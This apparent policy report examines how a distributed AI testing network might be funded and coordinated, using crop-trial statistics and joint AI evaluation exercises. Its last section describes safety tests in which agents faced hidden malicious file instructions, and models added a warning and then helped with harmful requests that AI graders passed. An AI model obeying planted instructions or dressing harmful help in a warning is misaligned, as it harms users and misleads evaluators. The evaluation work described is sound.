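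### Ten state budgets or one federal line

Supporters of a distributed network could argue that ten state budgets are safer than one line in the federal budget. Part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose each state pays for its own station and has a 10 percent chance of cutting off the money in any given year. If the states decide independently, there is only about a 35 percent chance that all ten stations keep their money, but an almost 99 percent chance that at least seven do. With a single federal line and the same 10 percent risk, the whole network would lose its money about one year in ten.

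A network with many funders would often lose a little of its funding but rarely all of it. This is a good trade for a testing network, provided that other stations can take over the tests of a station that loses its funding.

However, a recession reduces tax revenue in most states at once, and nearly all of them have to balance their budgets, so several might cut funding for their stations in the same year. Even without cuts, state support may stay flat for years, as it did for the land-grant system from 2008 to 2018.

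A matching rule makes state and federal budgets depend on each other even more. While federal money continues, this protects the stations. If a governor cuts $1 million from a station's match, the station may lose $2 million because the federal dollars go too, so a legislature that understands the rule will look for savings elsewhere. But if Washington stops paying, the rule no longer gives the state any reason to contribute. The Tennessee report warns that federal cuts would probably lower state and county support as well. That warning comes from the universities that would lose the money, and since Congress has not abolished Hatch funding, nobody knows how many states would replace it.

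Under a dollar-for-dollar match, each state in the illustrative network would have to contribute about $2.5 million a year. Iowa or Nebraska might reasonably ask why its taxpayers should pay to test models for the whole country. A state that funds a wheat trial gets results that apply to its own soil and weather, but the results of an AI test are useful everywhere, so every state has an incentive to let the others pay.

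Federal funding may be safer than it looks, at least for agriculture. Hatch money goes to all 50 states, so every senator has a home-state station to defend. In the year the House kept Hatch Act funding at $265 million, its figure for the National Science Foundation, which relies mainly on competitive grants, was $7 billion, down from $8.75 billion. But the House also kept funding level for agriculture's main competitive grant program. Agriculture's supporters in Congress may therefore have mattered more than the Hatch formula, and AI buyers have no comparable lobby.

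Ten stations would give only 20 senators a local reason to defend the network. Putting a station of the same size in every state would cost about $254 million a year, excluding coordination costs, which is nearly as much as the Hatch appropriation. Smaller stations would be cheaper, but few could run difficult tests.

A network could reduce these risks by funding different work from different sources. States might pay for tests that matter to their own hospitals, schools and businesses, while a federal formula paid for tests of national importance. Allowing stations to carry money over, as Hatch stations do, would help them cope with a late budget. No single state has much reason to support the coordinating office, but losing it would affect every station. Under the same 4 percent rule, covering the office's $4.5 million annual cost would require an endowment of about $113 million, and covering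 the whole network would require about $1.4 billion.

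## Getting separate stations to work as one network

The illustrative budget for ten stations includes a coordinating office of 15 people. They would agree with the stations on a common protocol, the rules that every station follows when it runs a test. They would assign each test to one station, or to several if it needs repeating. They would also collect all the stations' data in the same format and settle disputes, such as a developer's complaint that a station ran its model badly.

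Exchanging data requires little authority. Someone has to send out a template, set a deadline and follow up on late submissions, but stations that want to see each other's results will mostly cooperate. Stations can also write a protocol by agreement. In AI testing, though, someone would need the authority to make final decisions, because a model could become obsolete while ten universities were still debating a time limit.

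Dividing the labor by consent is harder, because most scientists would rather invent a new test than repeat an old one. A coordinator doesn't have to give orders, but it needs money to reward the stations that take the dull work. Whoever settles disputes between a station and a developer must have the authority to bind both, and shouldn't work for either.

### The Uniform Soybean Tests

In 1936, the U.S. Regional Soybean Laboratory in Urbana, Illinois, founded the Uniform Soybean Tests so that public breeders could get field data from several states, according to Gillen's *National USDA Uniform Soybean Tests*. Annual reports on the northern tests began in 1941, and the program expanded to the South in 1943, during a wartime shortage of vegetable oil. The USDA's Agricultural Research Service (ARS) now coordinates the northern tests from Purdue University in Indiana and the southern ones from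 Stoneville, Mississippi.

*The Uniform Soybean Tests, Northern Region, 2025* (Cai and Brock, 2025) lists 43 sites in ten states and three Canadian provinces. State universities run most of the American sites. Breeders at these universities enter experimental lines that they hope to release as new varieties, and grow each other's lines as well as their own.

The network divides the field work by maturity group, and so roughly by latitude. A station in northern Minnesota therefore doesn't spend plots on a line meant for Kansas. The main tests of conventional soybeans in 2025 were:

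| Maturity group | Sites | Reference variety | Earlier check | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (farthest north) | 10 | MN0083 | none | MN0095 |
| 0 | 9 | ND Dickey | MN0095 | MN1511CN |
| I | 15 | MN1511CN | ND Dickey | MN1905CN |
| II | 15 | IA2102 | MN1905CN | U14-910097 |
| III | 13 | U19-604203 | U14-910097 | LD07-3395bf |
| IV | 8 | LD15-3818 | LD07-3395bf | K18-1994 |

The checks help breeders decide which group a new line belongs to. Each test also shares at least one variety with the next, so the six tests form a chain from Saskatchewan to southern Illinois. No station could create this chain alone, because its neighbors have to plant the same seed.

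The test for group 0 had 25 entries: four checks, 11 new lines from Minnesota, eight from North Dakota and two from the University of Guelph in Ontario.

The protocol sets strict rules for measurement and much looser ones for farming. At every site, a soybean counts as mature when 95 percent of its pods have ripened, and staff use the same 1-to-5 scale to score how far the plants have fallen over. But in the group 0 test, rows were 7 inches apart in Quebec and 30 inches apart in Minnesota, and planting dates ran from May 8 to May 31. An AI network could likewise fix how stations count a success while letting them use different tools for different kinds of customer.

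Someone still has to decide which data to trust. The soybean tests use the coefficient of variation, which measures how much yields differ between plots at a site for reasons other than the variety planted. If it exceeds 15 percent, the station should explain what went wrong, and the site's yields may be left out of the regional average. Cai and Brock left out two of the nine group 0 sites for exceeding that level, which changed the line that ranked first. The Minnesota line M19-137008 led with 54.0 bushels an acre, ahead of another Minnesota line with 53.7. With all nine sites included, the other line would have led by 51.2 to 51.0.

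Neither gap is large enough to matter to a farmer. But an AI developer that lost first place in this way would probably complain, and the coordinator would find that hard to answer if it had kept the excluded scores private. Cai and Brock printed the excluded scores, so anyone can redo the average.

Some measurements need special equipment or skill, so one laboratory does each of them for everyone. An ARS laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, measures protein and oil. The University of Missouri tests resistance to the cyst nematode by putting 1,000 eggs in each pot and later counting the female worms on the roots. Virginia Tech measures sugars. Using one laboratory for each measurement saves money and avoids differences between laboratories, but it means nobody routinely checks Missouri's worm counts. An AI network that gave each specialist test to one station would run the same risk of missing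 errors.

Coordinating the tests costs little. Cai and Brock do it as part of a research project on root rot, and they also grow the tests at three sites in Indiana. ARS, the universities and the United Soybean Board, which spends a national levy on growers, share the cost. The board gave $57,530 in 2019. Breeders released 131 varieties and breeding lines based on the northern data between 2013 and 2018, according to Gillen. An AI office of 15 people would be much larger, partly because its tests would probably need revising more often than the soybean protocol, which changes little from year to year.

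The network has almost no procedures for settling disputes. After a line's first year of preliminary tests, the breeders review the results and decide together whether to test it further. If they can't agree, the breeder who created the line usually decides. After two years in the main tests, that breeder's institution can release the line under its own policy. ARS does not vouch for a line's parentage or take responsibility for the accuracy of the data that stations submit.

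That rule would be a bad one for AI because it would let a developer overrule the testers about its own model. It works for soybeans partly because the testers and the entrants are the same people. A breeder who advanced a poor line would waste the plots of colleagues whose help he or she would need again the following spring.

The Uniform Tests are also weaker evidence for an AI network than they seem, because they cover lines from public breeders, while most of the seed that farmers buy comes from companies. Each state tests commercial seed under its own rules, including the moisture content at which it reports yields. The public breeders cooperate because each of them needs fields in other states. The manager of a state's commercial trial answers to local growers and fee-paying companies, and gains little by using the same rules as other states. AI stations, like the commercial trials,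 would be testing other people's products, so they would need some other reason to work together.

### Federal money for joint research

Congress gives the experiment stations a reason to work together by reserving a share of Hatch Act money for multistate research, at least $66 million in fiscal 2026. To qualify, a station must work with another station, ARS, or a college or university on a problem that concerns more than one state. According to the White House budget office, OMB, federal officials annually review and approve the projects and their budgets, and adjust the states' allocations to support them.

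The *Hatch Act of 1887* (2008) also lets the secretary of agriculture use administrative money to pay for non-federal scientists to travel to research planning meetings.

At the annual review, officials can notice when two groups of stations propose the same study. But apparently no one has published an evaluation of how much duplication remains or whether the fund has reduced it. Stations could also satisfy the rule by using the label "joint project" for work they had already planned.

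Some repetition is deliberate, as when nine sites grow the same 25 soybean entries. In AI testing, it would be wasteful for ten stations to each write their own version of the same programming test. If Congress reserved a quarter of the illustrative network's station budget for joint tests, the coordinating office would have about $12.7 million a year for them. It could pay several stations to repeat an important test and decline to fund yet another version of an easy one.

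### The National Proving Grounds Network

In April 2026 the USDA launched the National Proving Grounds Network for AgTech to test AI products for farms, such as weeding robots and sprayers that recognize weeds. ARS leads the network, and land-grant universities will be the main testing partners (USDA 2026). Grand Farm, a North Dakota research campus that works with technology companies, manages the program.

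USDA describes the procedure in a set of questions and answers. Companies apply through Grand Farm, which handles the logistics. After a readiness review, the product goes through standardized field tests, and the department certifies the results. The tests start with weed control. University specialists will rate the weeds by eye, while software measures weed density and coverage from images taken before and after the product is used. Comparing the software's measurements with the visual ratings should show whether the software can be trusted.

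Beach (2026) reported in *North Dakota to lead nation in federal ag tech research initiative* that the network's first year of research covers only North Dakota and Georgia, and that other states can propose sites after the department has reviewed the results. A University of Georgia researcher told Beach that a robot taught to recognize weeds in North Dakota would have to learn a different set in Georgia. That is a good reason to test such a robot in more than one state, but it wouldn't apply to most tests of a chatbot.

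Beach also reported that $11 million would launch the network. The Office of Senator John Hoeven (2026) describes the $11 million as the total so far for an older agreement between Grand Farm, North Dakota State University and ARS. That total includes $2 million from fiscal 2026 that the USDA is using to set up the program office, so the money for the network itself may be closer to $2 million. Companies may also pay "nominal" entry fees.

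Grand Farm's other work creates a conflict of interest. It has attracted more than 20 startups to North Dakota, according to the North Dakota News Cooperative's *Grand Farm provides tech fix for farmers' most pressing needs*. A brochure for its Georgia site, UGA Grand Farm's *2026 Partnership Land Rental* (2026), quotes a founder who praises Grand Farm as a field trial partner and "a strong advocate for our growth", and credits it with introductions to investors. An organization that helps companies raise money has a reason to hope their products do well in its trials. The arrangement leaves certification to the USDA, which reduces the conflict, but Grand Farm still deals with the companies and provides facilities for the tests.

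The network does not appear to have published any product results by early December 2026. The USDA plans to share them through online dashboards, field days and demonstrations, but was still working out the details when it answered the questions. Companies can have unfinished products tested under non-disclosure terms. That may be a reasonable way to attract companies if the network publishes results for every product on sale, including those that fail.

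### Europe's test facilities and a plan for hospitals

The European Union has a much larger network for AI products. In June 2023 the European Commission, member states and 128 partners launched four Testing and Experimentation Facilities worth €220 million, according to the Commission's *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions* (2023). Half the money comes from an EU program over five years, and the rest from national, regional and other sources. Each facility is itself a network. The one for cities, led by the Technical University of Denmark, began with 33 partners in 11 countries.

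The four facilities described in the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* were still operating when the Commission last updated it in September 2026. They divide the work by industry: farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. Dividing by industry would suit frontier models better than dividing by latitude, as the soybean breeders did. A station with access to a teaching hospital could test medical advice, while another worked with courts or schools.

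The Commission funded a separate body, CoordinaTEF, to link the four facilities. It looks for common problems and tries to save money "by avoiding duplicated efforts", according to Adra's *CoordinaTEF*. Its tasks in the call for applicants, reproduced in Ideal-ist's *DIGITAL-2023-CLOUD-AI-04-COORDINATEF*, also included producing a catalogue of shared services, helping to combine national and EU money, and advising the facilities on how to support themselves. CoordinaTEF mostly provides services to the facilities, and it does not seem to have the power to overrule one of them about a test.

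At the launch, FBK's *Europe launches massive AI test facilities* (2023) promised that the facilities would act as "filters and safeguards between technology providers and society". Their main customers are the technology providers, who come for help in getting a product ready for the market. This work is useful, but it is closer to a company's private field trial than to a public one, because buyers get no table comparing the products. An interim evaluation of the EU program by the consultants Technopolis Group lists the facilities among the program's major achievements, but it covers everything from supercomputers to cybersecurity, so it has little on how good the tests are.

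The Commission also plans to test generative AI. The consultancy Tikopro's *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions* describes a forthcoming call for proposals for a new facility with sites in at least three countries and an indicative budget of €10 million. Proposals are due in the second quarter of 2027. The facility would test European companies' applications, such as a record-keeping assistant for a hospital, and only organizations from eligible countries could use the facility. It would therefore not compare the American models on which many such applications may run.

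In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose participants include the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft, planned a network that would have published its results. The coalition would agree on standards and accredit "assurance labs" at institutions such as Mayo and Duke University. The labs would test health care models before sale, and a national registry would make the models' "report cards" public. After a hospital installed a model, a lab would check how well it worked with the local records system and whether its accuracy drifted. The coalition's co-founder Brian Anderson told Becker's Hospital Review that he expected at least six labs, and perhaps 12, by the end of the year.

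It is unclear how many of them ever opened. The plan gave one body authority over the standards and left the testing to others, which is a sensible way to get comparable results. But technology companies helped run that body, so they would have had some influence over the tests of their own products.

### The International Network

The closest thing to a coordinated network for frontier AI is a group of government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after its American and British members dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name also fits a narrower purpose of agreeing on how to measure AI.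 The United Kingdom coordinates the network for 2026.

In December 2025 the American center, then called CAISI, hosted the members in San Diego. In February 2026 the Network published what they had agreed, in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report each evaluation separately. They should make clear whether they are measuring a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, because the two can differ greatly. The members also agreed that evaluators should:

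- check for faults in the test, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did
- estimate the uncertainty in their results and use realistic set-ups
- consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work less well in some of them
- write headline findings that a non-specialist can understand

This is good advice, but it is much less specific than the soybean protocol. Two laboratories could follow all of it and still use very different harnesses. The members have run joint tests of AI models, but they had not agreed on how much freedom a standard report template should allow.

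They left four other questions open. Should evaluators start from a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm? What should they do first when they are short of money and people? How much should they reveal about a dangerous ability? How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone?

The members had made progress on some of these by the time they met in Seoul, alongside the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three papers, each by a different institute. For testing whole systems, Singapore's institute recommended realistic test environments and a mix of automatic and human scoring. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.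 France's advised evaluators to ask which decision a test will inform, and to begin with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile. The institutes had divided some of the work, but none of the three papers covered the theory of harm or the report template.

The Network also completed its first best-practice document, for outside evaluators. It explains how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring rules comparable, and draw out a model's capabilities, as well as what records to keep. The next round of guidance will focus on AI agents.

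These are recommendations, and a government can ignore them. The American center's pause in public reports began four months after the members endorsed transparent evaluations. The members also have national interests to defend. When the February document appeared, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. If the British and American bodies disagreed about whether an American model was dangerous, the British body, as coordinator, could organize a discussion, but it would also be a party to the dispute.

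## Why variety trials are spread over many sites, and how results are compared

Two testing bodies can disagree about the same product without either having made a mistake. This happens often in seed trials, because the best variety in one place may not be the best in another. Public trials therefore grow the same varieties at many sites, and statisticians have worked out how many sites and years a fair comparison needs.

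### When the ranking reverses

Suppose a station grows two wheat varieties on a river plain and on a dry hillside. These yields, in bushels per acre, are invented:

| Variety | River plain | Hillside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Average | 75 | 53 | 64 |

If variety A yields 10 bushels an acre more than variety B on the plain and 6 fewer on the hillside, its average across the two sites is 2 bushels higher. A hillside farmer who chose A because of that average would lose 6 bushels an acre.

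Each yield in the table is a sum of parts. The overall average is 64 bushels. A averages 1 bushel more than that across the two sites, and the plain averages 11 bushels more across the two varieties. If nothing else mattered, A would yield 64 + 1 + 11 = 76 on the plain. It yields 80, and the extra 4 bushels are the interaction, the part of a result that arises because varieties respond differently in different places. Without interaction, A would beat B by 2 bushels at both sites, so a station could rank them by testing at either one.

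Years affect yields in the same way, so the full sum is longer:

yield = overall average + variety + site + year + site-by-year + variety-by-site + variety-by-year + residual

The site-by-year part covers events such as a hailstorm that damages every variety at one site in one summer. The variety-by-site part covers differences that last from year to year, as when A always does well on the plain. The variety-by-year part covers a season that suits one variety across the whole country, perhaps because a wet spring spreads a fungus that this variety resists. The residual combines effects specific to one variety at one site in one year with plot error, which comes from chance differences in soil and measurement between individual plots.

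*Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield* (Laidig, Piepho and colleagues, 2016) analyzed German official trials from 1983 to 2014. After allowing for long-term trends, it found that differences between varieties explained only 9 percent of the variation in yield, while site, year and the combination of the two explained 76 percent. The remaining 15 percent came from interactions between variety and site or year, and from plot error.

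That 76 percent does not affect comparisons between varieties if they all grow in the same trials. A hailstorm that takes 20 bushels from both A and B leaves the difference between them unchanged. *Fisher's Ideas and the Design of Field Experiments* (Piepho, 2026) shows that the error in such a comparison depends only on the interactions with variety and on plot error.

### How many sites and how many years

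Ronald Fisher, the statistician who worked out the principles of modern field trials at England's Rothamsted station, argued that the precision of a series of trials depends mainly on the number of sites and less on the precision of each trial, especially when the differences between varieties change a lot from site to site. Extra plots in the same field reduce the error caused by variation between plots, but they can't show how a variety would do elsewhere.

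For a network with *L* sites and *Y* years, the uncertainty in a variety's average is:

*V* = (variety-by-site variance) ÷ *L* + (variety-by-year variance) ÷ *Y* + (residual variance) ÷ (*L* × *Y*)

A variance measures how widely something varies, in squared units. The smallest gap that the network can distinguish from chance follows from *V*:

least significant difference ≈ 2 × √(2*V*)

The 2 under the root is there because both varieties' averages are uncertain. The 2 in front gives about 95 percent confidence.

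Published figures for these variances exist. For *Evaluation and optimization of wheat and maize national evaluation systems in Europe*, Ramakers, Malik and colleagues assembled official trial data from seven countries for 2003 to 2018. For German wheat, they estimated a variety-by-site variance of 0.015, a variety-by-year variance of 0.021 and a residual variance of 0.147, all in squared tonnes per hectare. German wheat trials typically use 17 sites and three years, according to Ramakers (2025), in *Analysis Code*. That gives:

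*V* = 0.015 ÷ 17 + 0.021 ÷ 3 + 0.147 ÷ 51 = 0.0009 + 0.0070 + 0.0029 = 0.0108

The least significant difference is then 2 × √0.0216, or 0.29 tonnes per hectare. A tonne of wheat per hectare is about 15 bushels an acre. The same calculation for other combinations of sites and years gives:

| Sites | Years | Total trials | Least significant difference (tonnes per hectare) | In bushels per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
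| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.21 | 18.0 |
| 17 | 1 | 17 | 0.49 | 7.3 |
| 51 | 1 | 51 | 0.44 | 6.5 |
| 17 | 3 | 51 | 0.29 | 4.4 |
| 34 | 3 | 102 | 0.27 | 4.0 |
| 17 | 6 | 102 | 0.22 | 3.2 |

One trial in one year can hardly tell any two good varieties apart. The winter wheat trial near North Platte, Nebraska, had a much smaller limit of 4.6 bushels, but that limit used a slightly lower confidence level and accounted only for chance differences between plots in one field. It was suitable for deciding which variety had done best in that field in 2026, but a farmer choosing seed for another farm and year also has to allow for the interactions.

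Going from one site to 17 helps a great deal, but doubling that to 34 adds little. With 17 sites and three years, the variety-by-year part already makes up about two-thirds of *V*, and new sites can't reduce it. If a mild winter favored one variety all over Germany, it would raise that variety's yields at the extra sites too. Even with unlimited sites, three years of trials could not detect a gap smaller than 0.24 tonnes. Doubling the years instead of the sites takes the same 102 trials and gives a clearly better result.

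Testing over more years delays the results. Soybean varieties stay on the market for only about seven years, so a six-year trial would compare them very well but finish when they were about to be replaced. A network can add sites whenever it has the money, but it has to wait a year to test varieties in another year's weather.

The best balance between sites and years also depends on the place. In eastern Austria, Ramakers and colleagues found almost no variety-by-site variance in wheat but a variety-by-year variance of 0.072, more than three times Germany's. In northern France, the variety-by-site variance was larger than the variety-by-year variance, at 0.053 against 0.032. A French network with ten sites and two years would still get more of its error from the years, because averaging divides the variety-by-site variance by ten and the variety-by-year variance by only two. Any network testing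 wheat or AI models has to estimate such variances before it can know how many stations a test needs.

The formula also treats the sites as a random sample of the places where farmers will grow the crop. In 1935 Fisher distinguished the best variety on the fields used in a trial from "the best over the whole area deemed suitable for this type of crop" (quoted in Piepho, 2025). Trial results support a claim about the whole area only if the fields represent it. If a network used only research farms with good soil, adding more of them would not show how the varieties perform on poorer soil.

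### What Europe's official trials can distinguish

Germany tests about 900 new varieties of more than 30 plant species each year, at up to 25 sites, according to *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops* (Laidig, Piepho and colleagues, 2014). Only about a fifth reach the market. Winter wheat varieties that pass the three years of official trials usually spend two more years in trials run by the German states before anyone recommends them to farmers.

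At the end of official testing, the least significant difference for wheat ranged from 0.29 to 0.56 tonnes per hectare across the European networks, so Germany's network is among the more precise. For corn (maize), the range was 0.38 to 0.81 tonnes. *Evaluation and optimization of wheat and maize national evaluation systems in Europe* concluded that the networks already had about the right number of sites for testing periods of two or three years.

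Soybean trials are less precise. In *Evaluation and improvement of two European soybean VCU networks*, Ramakers, Malik and colleagues (2026) studied Austria, which typically uses eight sites, and France, which uses ten. (VCU stands for "value for cultivation and use".) After two years, the trials could separate two varieties only if their yields differed by at least 7.3 percent of a top variety's yield in Austria, or 7.8 percent in France. The threshold for the wheat networks was between 3.1 and 7.5 percent.

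A gap of more than 7 percent is large compared with the progress breeders make. New soybean varieties raised yields by about 2 percent a year in Austria and 0.9 percent in France. At those rates, a variety would have to be about four years newer than an older one in Austria, or nine in France, before the official trials could show that it was better. The French figures are less certain than the Austrian ones because they rest on only 20 varieties. Adding sites would have helped only slightly in either country, while a third year of trials would have cut the smallest detectable gap to about 6.1 percent in Austria and 6.5 percent in France.

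The same trials measured protein content much more precisely, to about 2 percent. Protein content depends mostly on the variety, and the ranking of varieties changes little from place to place. A program can therefore test some qualities at a few sites and save its large networks for qualities such as yield, where the ranking changes greatly between sites.

### Comparing varieties that never shared a field

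The formula for *V* assumes that both varieties grew in every trial. But varieties enter and leave the trials each year, so two varieties tested five years apart may never have grown in the same one. The German wheat data that Laidig and colleagues analyzed in 2016 covered only about 1.6 percent of the possible combinations of variety, site and year.

Checks fill the gap. Suppose one trial includes variety C, another includes variety D, and both include the same check. Again the yields are invented:

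| Variety | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 60 | 75 |
| C | 66 | not grown |
| D | not grown | 78 |

D yielded 78 bushels and C yielded 66. But the check yielded 15 bushels more in D's trial than in C's, which suggests that conditions there were much better. C beat the check by 6 bushels and D beat it by only 3, so C is probably the better variety by about 3 bushels. A seed dealer who advertised only the raw yields would mislead customers, even though the figures were accurate.

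This indirect comparison is less precise than a direct one because it depends on four uncertain averages instead of two. If all four are equally uncertain, the variance of the comparison doubles and the least significant difference grows by a factor of √2, for example from 4 bushels to 5.7. Using several checks makes the increase smaller. With *k* checks the factor is √(1 + 1/*k*), so three checks bring the least significant difference down to 4.6 bushels. Every official German trial includes at least three well-established varieties as checks.

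Researchers can now fit a single statistical model to all the trials instead of doing this subtraction one pair at a time. The model estimates the conditions in each trial from every variety that the trial shares with others. The Uniform Soybean Tests rely on a similar chain of shared varieties from north to south.

A check can also lose yield as fungi adapt to it and its resistance weakens, which makes newer varieties look better than they are. Laidig and colleagues estimated this ageing by comparing plots with and without fungicide. Assuming fungicide fully protected the treated plots, untreated winter wheat lost about 0.03 tonnes per hectare for each year of a variety's age. Over ten years the loss is 0.29 tonnes, as much as the smallest gap the German network can detect. German wheat checks stay in the trials for about seven years on average, and new ones join while some of the old ones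 are still growing, so the link never depends on a single ageing variety.

### Joining national networks

A variety registered in one European country may go on sale in others that have never tested it, as *Connecting variety trialling systems across two countries* (2025) points out. A French farmer may have only German results for a variety. Raw German yields won't help much, because the weather, the soil and the rules for fertilizer and crop protection differ between the two countries.

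Varieties tested in both countries make it possible to translate the results. They show how closely performance in one country follows performance in the other, which statisticians express as a genetic correlation. A correlation of 1 means the varieties' underlying differences follow the same pattern in both countries, and 0 means results from one country don't help predict results in the other. Ramakers estimated a correlation of about 0.87 for wheat in Germany and the Czech Republic, using 207 German and 143 Czech varieties, with only 23 in common. For corn, *Assessing the between-country genetic correlation in maize yield* (Malik, Buntaran and colleagues, 2022) found 0.89 between Germany and Poland, but Ramakers found only 0.77 between Germany and France.

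Joint analysis improved the precision of comparisons by up to 46 percent for wheat and 27 percent for corn, according to *European variety testing improves when countries link their data* (2026) from Wageningen University & Research (WUR), the Dutch university that led the European studies. These gains cost little because the countries had already run the trials.

The 46 percent figure needs some care, though, because the largest gains came in comparisons between varieties that had not been in the same network, where the alternative was little or no local evidence. In the soybean study, Ramakers and colleagues found that linking Austria and France reduced the detectable gap by 3 to 9 percentage points when a country had tested neither variety itself. When both countries had tested both varieties, the reduction was at most 0.64 points. Linking networks mainly widens the range of products that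 a buyer can compare, and does much less to make the comparisons a country could already make more precise.

It also works only if conditions in the two countries are reasonably alike. Ramakers and colleagues treated the Austrian and French sites as samples from one population of environments, but acknowledged that this may not match biological reality. They had too little soil and weather data to check.

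### Trial plots and ordinary farms

A network can rank varieties precisely and still overstate what farmers will harvest. Trend lines fitted by Laidig and colleagues in a 2016 study put German winter wheat yields in 2014 at 10.6 tonnes per hectare in official trials and 8.0 on farms. Their 2014 study, which covered more crops, found that farm yields in 2012 fell short of trial yields by 23 percent for winter wheat and 43 percent for winter rye.

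One of the three main reasons given for the gap in wheat is that officials drop a trial if frost, drought or flattened plants prevent a fair comparison. This makes the ranking more reliable, but it also removes some of the worst fields from the trial average, while farmers' averages still include theirs.

Farmers also grow older varieties than those in the trials. Counting from its first trial, the average wheat variety was 10.5 years old on farms and 3.5 years old in the trials. Breeding added about 0.056 tonnes per hectare a year, so a seven-year lag would account for roughly 0.4 tonnes of the 2.6-tonne gap.

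The third reason, perhaps the most important, is money. Trials use the best local practice for fertilizer and fungicide, but a farmer stops spending when another bag of fertilizer costs more than the extra grain will earn. Some of the gap is therefore sensible. Farm management matters in the Netherlands too. Seed World's *Why Wheat Yields in North-West Europe Have Stalled* reports that Wageningen researchers blamed decades of flat Dutch wheat yields on management rather than on climate change or the limits of the varieties.

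Selection may exaggerate the results a little further, because officials keep the varieties that did best in the trials, and some of those did well partly by luck. When Laidig and colleagues left out each wheat variety's first three years of testing, the estimated yearly gain from breeding fell from 0.053 to 0.047 tonnes per hectare.

If two varieties both yield a quarter less on the farm than in the trial, the better one is still better, so a farmer choosing between them may not care about the gap. The trials predicted differences in baking quality on farms well. Across 86 varieties, the correlation between trial and farm results was 0.80 for protein content and 0.93 for a standard measure of protein quality. But the farm survey reported yield only as a national average, so Laidig and colleagues could not check how well the trials predicted yield rankings.

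Trials and farms can show different trends even when they rank varieties the same way. In Germany, the protein content of wheat suitable for baking fell by 7 percent in the trials from 1983 to 2014 but rose slightly on farms. The farm figures came from a national survey that collects about 2,000 grain samples every year. The trials treated every variety at a site alike, while farmers switched to varieties with better baking quality, which earned higher prices, and gave them extra nitrogen late in the season.

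## What varies when several laboratories test the same AI model

Wheat trials need many sites because the best variety on one soil may do poorly on another. But an AI model's weights are the same everywhere, and stations in different states would often send their questions to the same data center. A critic could therefore object that spreading AI tests over ten states adds expense without making the tests more informative.

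The objection is right about distance. But a score depends on much more than the weights, and laboratories can differ in:

- the harness, including how it retries after an error and when it stops
- the prompts, such as whether the model sees solved examples before each question
- tool access, such as whether the model can run programs
- token limits, which cap how much text the model can produce
- the graders, whether people or other AI models, who decide if an answer is acceptable
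- the model version, if the developer updates its model between tests
- the language of the test
- knowledge of how people in a particular place or profession use the model

Even an open model can differ from one laboratory to another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the same model's capabilities may differ noticeably between hosting companies, for example because one stores the weights less precisely. It adds that answers can vary between runs even when a laboratory sets the model's randomness to zero.

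### Three joint exercises

Members of the International Network have published three exercises in which several countries worked on the same AI tests to learn about methods rather than rank models.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | All members except the United States | All members except the United States |
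| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy and similar harms | 156 per language on fraud and data leaks, plus 119 on hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |

In the 2024 exercise, all three institutes showed Llama eight solved examples before each mathematics problem and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore still scored it at 89.9 percent, while the American institute scored it at 96.4. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different rules for picking the final answer out of the model's text, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The British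 score was 94.8.

On the reading test, the institutes chose different prompts. The American team asked the model for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions and got 82.7. Singapore and the United Kingdom used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. Nobody had made a mistake, and the institutes suggested reporting the range of scores that different prompts produce.

The laboratories tested only one model, so these gaps don't show that they would have ranked two models differently. Careful instructions might have added nine points to every model's score, leaving their ranking unchanged.

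Most of the difficulty in the February 2025 exercise was in grading. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then graded them again.

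The AI grader disagreed with the people on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones. Disagreement exceeded 5 percent in six of the ten languages. Most often, the tested model had given a warning and then helped with the harmful request, and the AI grader had counted the warning as sufficient. People judged 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, but the AI grader flagged only 41 of those. In the other model's set, it flagged 11 of 30. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so a laboratory that relied on it alone would have made both models look safer than they were.

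Human graders disagreed with each other too. One prompt asked how a rogue agent had learned to disable copyright enforcement. The model gave similar answers in English and French, but the French grader thought the answer gave usable instructions and the English grader did not. Some Korean reviewers changed their verdicts when they looked at an answer again.

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model handled an average of 46 percent of the fraud and data-leak tasks safely, and the other 23 percent. Handling a task safely could mean refusing to find a fake passport or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI graders disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 percent of the tasks. Those rates were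 higher than in February, but the models and tasks had changed. The organizers had also stopped showing people the AI graders' verdicts before they graded the tasks themselves, which may explain part of the increase.

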